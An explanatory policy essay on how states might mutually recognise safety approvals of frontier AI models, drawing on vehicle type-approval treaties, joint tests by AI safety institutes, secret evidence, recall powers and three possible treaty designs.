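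Suppose the states amended M's regulation every three months and, as with the steering rule, accepted old approvals for two more years. At any time, certificates issued under the current version or any of the previous eight would be valid. The thirty-nine importing states would have to admit models that had passed tests those states no longer considered adequate.

If old approvals stayed valid for only three months, developers would have to return to their authority up to four times a year, and the authorities might not have enough testers. States could instead opt out of individual amendments, but each disagreement would make recognition less useful. M's certificate might then be valid in thirty-one countries under one version of the rules and in nine under another.

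The best compromise is probably to collect routine changes to the tests into one annual version and use temporary tests for emergencies. States would have to accept any certificate issued under the current version until it expired, at most a year later. Developers would then face one planned examination a year, and states could prepare for the next version. In return, every state would have to let the committee impose an emergency test on short notice, even on a model its own authority had approved.

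## Would states accept one another's approvals of AI models?

A state that admitted M, the imagined AI model, on a foreign certificate would let another government decide whether M could enter its market. Vehicle regulators accept this because they apply the same regulation, broadly trust one another's laboratories, can ask for the file behind an approval, and can ban a product that breaches the rules. Governments have begun to develop common tests for AI models, but they have agreed on very little about how to share evidence or deal with a bad approval.

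### A standard to recognise

No treaty sets technical requirements for frontier models. The UN's closest attempt comes from WP.6, a working party on product regulation in the same UN commission (UNECE) as the vehicle forum, WP.29. UNECE's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out a voluntary arrangement for products and services that contain AI, except self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons. The arrangement includes generative AI offered as an online service, so it could cover M's chatbot.

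Under the arrangement, the supplier's own declaration may be enough for limited-risk products, while high-risk products would preferably get an independent assessment. A government agency that adopts the arrangement signals that it accepts such assessments, even outside existing recognition agreements.

But the arrangement sets no pass marks and acknowledges that meeting a standard cannot by itself show that an AI system is safe. It recommends that assessors list the situations a system could face and test the most probable and most dangerous ones. Two authorities could follow this advice for M and still test different situations. UNECE planned to apply the principles first in sectors such as medical devices, electrical appliances and toys, where a product's purpose is much clearer than M's.

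The arrangement also lists ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. To get a certificate, a company must show an auditor that it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects its mistakes. Anthropic has held one since January 2025. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so M could be dangerous even if its developer deserved the certificate.

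Accreditation networks can help these certificates gain recognition in other countries. A national accreditation body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent. Two networks, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers, have linked such bodies in roughly a hundred economies. Members assess one another and treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. The networks don't oblige governments to accept a result, and they can't supply a test where none exists. But if states agreed on how to test M's filters, they could use the networks to find competent laboratories.

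### Three joint tests

An international network of AI safety institutes, with members from nine countries and the European Union, has published three joint tests. These are the best evidence on whether authorities can get comparable results.

| Date | Leaders | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and 14 languages |
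| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages, Britain for hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language part | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for hacking | Unnamed | AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first test. Singapore's institute initially found that the model scored 89.9 per cent on school mathematics problems, while the United States' institute found 96.4 per cent. The institutes shared their code and output logs and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how long the answers could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

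They also disagreed on reading comprehension, but in this case because they had chosen to test it differently. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent more time improving the instructions. They measured a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a treaty had required stricter safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more, only the American result would have triggered them.

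In the second test, safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Another AI model also judged the answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of those in Japanese. Japan would therefore have good reason to ask for tests in Japanese before accepting a certificate for M.

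Agents were harder to judge. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the third test, one model passed about 46 per cent of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. The AI judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. People also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity.

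In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models ten attempts at each problem. On a set of 79 problems, one model's results varied between success and failure on 45, and the other's did on 39. Two laboratories that ran each problem once could therefore easily have reached different results for the same model. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but only a little over the next five.

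The institutes ran these exercises to improve their methods and did not decide whether any model was fit for release. The pilot is encouraging because experts who met every week could explain their differences. But they were testing a published model on public questions. With M, they might have to compare secret tests for weapons advice and would be less free to share their logs.

### Who can run the tests

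*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten institutes did in the joint tests. Eight ran models at least once, but only Singapore and Britain did so in all three tests. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada lacked the means to run models or took on other work instead.

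The United States did not take part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. Under a treaty with forty members, perhaps eight authorities would start with some public record of joint testing, and the other thirty-two would depend on them. Small states also rely on other countries' experts under vehicle treaties, but there they can at least see which numerical limits a headlamp has met.

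Even the better-equipped institutes are small compared with the industry. Business Quarter reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, put the British institute's funding at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much.

### Secret evidence

Under the vehicle treaty, an importing state can ask for the information behind an approval. M's approval file might contain a working attack on its filters or questions that reveal which weapons advice is correct. If the home authority sent the file to thirty-nine governments, someone might leak it or use what it contains, but if the authority kept it secret, the other governments would have to trust the approval without seeing the evidence for it.

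Companies currently control much of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement under which outside evaluators could publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. Even in the joint tests, the institutes did not publish which model had performed worse. In the second test they named the models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but anonymised their scores, and in the third they did not name the models.

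States could split the approval file in two. Every member would get the scores, the test settings and the number of attempts, while a few security-cleared experts chosen by the importing states could read the rest at the home authority's premises. Small states could share an expert. This arrangement would not help if the tests drew on secret intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, which a government might show only to close allies.

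### When an approval proves wrong

Article 4 of the vehicle treaty lets a state ban an approved product that breaches the regulation, and requires the authority that approved it to have the fault corrected. States have not agreed to anything similar for AI approvals. WP.6's arrangement recommends regular independent audits, the prompt withdrawal of products that no longer comply, and an international alert about critical faults, but adopting it is voluntary.

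A national ban would also protect people less for an AI model than for a car part. Japan can keep a dazzling headlamp off its roads by banning it, but if it bans M, a criminal elsewhere can still use M to attack a Japanese hospital. An authority that mistakenly approves M can therefore expose every other country, including those that refused M or never joined the treaty.

An AI treaty would need a way to suspend a model everywhere. The home authority might hesitate to suspend a model that its country's economy depended on, so a panel of other authorities could have the power to order a suspension within, say, 24 hours. Suspension would work only for a hosted service. In *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, Constantin (2026) reports that Metreweli told the Doha Forum, "Released models cannot be recalled."

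A second authority's examination before release would reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability. If each authority missed such an ability one time in five, two independent authorities would both miss it one time in twenty-five. In practice the gain would be smaller, because authorities that use the same tests are likely to miss the same dangers.

### Few developers and two rivals

Germany, Japan, France and South Korea all export cars, so each gains when the others accept its approvals. Nearly all frontier AI developers, however, are in the United States or China. Most other states would be accepting foreign approvals with few or none of their own for others to accept, and could offer little in return except access to their markets.

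The vehicle treaty lets a manufacturer choose a foreign authority, so M's developer could apply in London even if it were based in California. But the American government might object to a foreign laboratory examining one of America's most valuable technologies. It once asked companies not to share new models with the British institute before release, though it later changed its mind.

An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder. A thorough examination can reveal how a model works and how to attack it, and neither country would want the other's officials to know that about its models. Each might also see a refusal by the other as protectionism. Their rules have little in common, since China's tests mainly concern content and the United States has no authority that approves models.

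Metreweli, the UK spy chief, wants crisis hotlines with China and also wants both American and Chinese companies to let outsiders test new models before launch (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). Hotlines require far less trust than mutual recognition, because two rivals can warn each other about an incident without accepting each other's judgement of a model.

### Britain's fear of losing access

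Britain has one of the most experienced AI institutes but imports most of its frontier AI. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that the danger of legislating was that Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models". He also thought no country could pass an AI law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials fear that the British institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

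Companies sometimes delay or withhold products from a market. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after Britain and the United States. Meta withheld new image-processing Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. But the largest American developers still sell in the EU now that the AI Act applies to their models, so a large market can regulate without losing access altogether. Britain, with about 3 per cent of the world economy, has less bargaining power.

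The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. That is legally true, but it doesn't address Reynolds's worry that developers might refuse to sell on those terms.

Shared approval would work better than British approval alone, because a developer would lose far more by staying out of every participating market than by staying out of Britain. Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Singapore together make up about 30 per cent of the world economy. Developers might still stay out, since the US government could tell American companies not to submit their models. The UK AI Security Institute's early access to models also depends on developers' goodwill, which a larger market can't guarantee.

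Britain wants international rules and plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish.

British policy is less settled than Reynolds's remarks suggest. In October the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in the same month the government proposed a legal clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Reynolds opposes requiring every frontier model to be tested before release, but this power would let ministers choose which companies to examine.

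### Stopping a model at the border

Customs officers can hold an unapproved car at a port, and officials can refuse to register it. By contrast, when someone uses an AI model hosted abroad, only encrypted internet traffic crosses the border. A state can order internet providers to block the service and app stores to remove it, but users can often get around this with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

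Published weights are even harder to keep out, because anyone who downloads them once can make any number of copies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them.

States still have three kinds of leverage:

- **Market access.** A developer that wants to sell to banks and hospitals needs contracts, payments and usually a local office. A state can fine it or ban companies from buying its model. This would keep M out of most legitimate businesses but would hardly stop criminals.
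- **Cloud providers.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models from several developers and own data centres in many countries. A state could require them to offer local customers only approved models. But all three also develop or invest in AI, and some customers could move to hosts abroad.
- **Chips.** Advanced chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs many of them in the United States, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machines. The governments of these places could withhold chips from developers that refuse examination, but most other states could not.

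Chip controls work slowly, because a developer can keep using the chips it already has. They also do little to stop someone from running a copied model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than building one.

### Three designs compared

States could recognise more or less of one another's work.

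| Design | What a state accepts | What it avoids | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of approvals | Another authority's decision to admit M | Repeated tests and separate national decisions | Agreeing on acceptable risk, and limiting the damage from one mistake |
| Recognition of test reports | Another authority's measurements of M | Repeated tests, and the need to agree on acceptable risk | Secret evidence, and up to forty separate decisions |
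| International AI Organization | A finding that another country regulates AI adequately | Sharing each model's secrets with other states | Tracing AI in imports, and acting against a major power |

Mutual recognition of approvals would save M's developer the most time, but it depends on states agreeing on everything they have not yet settled. A limited version might cover only requirements that laboratories can measure, such as how long M's filters withstand attack. The thirty-nine importing states would accept that result but make their own judgements about misalignment and biological weapons.

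**Recognition of test reports** has a long record in chemical safety. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have had to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and standards of good practice. Each country still decides whether to allow a chemical. The OECD estimated in 2019 that accepting one another's data saved governments and companies €309 million a year.

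The report on M would have to state the exact version, instructions, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, since small differences in these changed the scores in the joint tests. Japan could then use the British measurements and still refuse M or require stronger filters. Japanese officials might also notice any British mistakes. The main disadvantage is delay, because forty governments might take months to read the same report. A treaty could give them thirty days to decide.

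Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of AI models or companies. It would check whether a country's regulator enforced agreed minimum standards for civilian AI. They based the idea on international bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering.

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The organisation could make such bans a condition of certification, so that members would have to enforce the rules unless they collectively agreed not to.

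National regulators would deal with the developers, so the organisation would not need to see M's weights or the secret parts of its tests. It could also monitor companies on behalf of countries that lacked the staff. But a good regulator can still make a bad decision about M. Members would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because nobody can reliably tell whether a foreign supplier used an uncertified model to write a program or design a machine part.

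The threat of exclusion can put pressure on smaller economies. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found in a 2021 IMF study that capital inflows to countries on the Financial Action Task Force's "grey list" fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Members would find it much harder to use this threat against the United States or China, since they would have to give up many of the goods and AI services they depend on.

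### Who could join first

Britain, Singapore, Japan, Australia, South Korea and the EU all ran models in the joint tests and could begin by recognising one another's test reports. They could start with hacking ability and the strength of filters, which their institutes can already measure to some extent, and test only hosted models. The EU can demand access to models under the AI Act, while most of the others would depend on voluntary cooperation until they passed laws of their own.

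Canada and Kenya could join at the same time, but the leading institutes should let them run tests as well as write and translate them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Otherwise the smaller members would still depend on reports they couldn't check.

American developers could submit their models without waiting for their government to join. The US government could supply test reports without promising to accept other states' decisions. China could exchange test methods and incident warnings before either side was ready to show the other its models.

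The International AI Organization would probably have to come later. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that it could begin with a few major players. But if the United States and China both stayed out, the founders would have to restrict trade with the two countries that supply most of their frontier AI. The founders would more likely weaken the rules or leave them unenforced.
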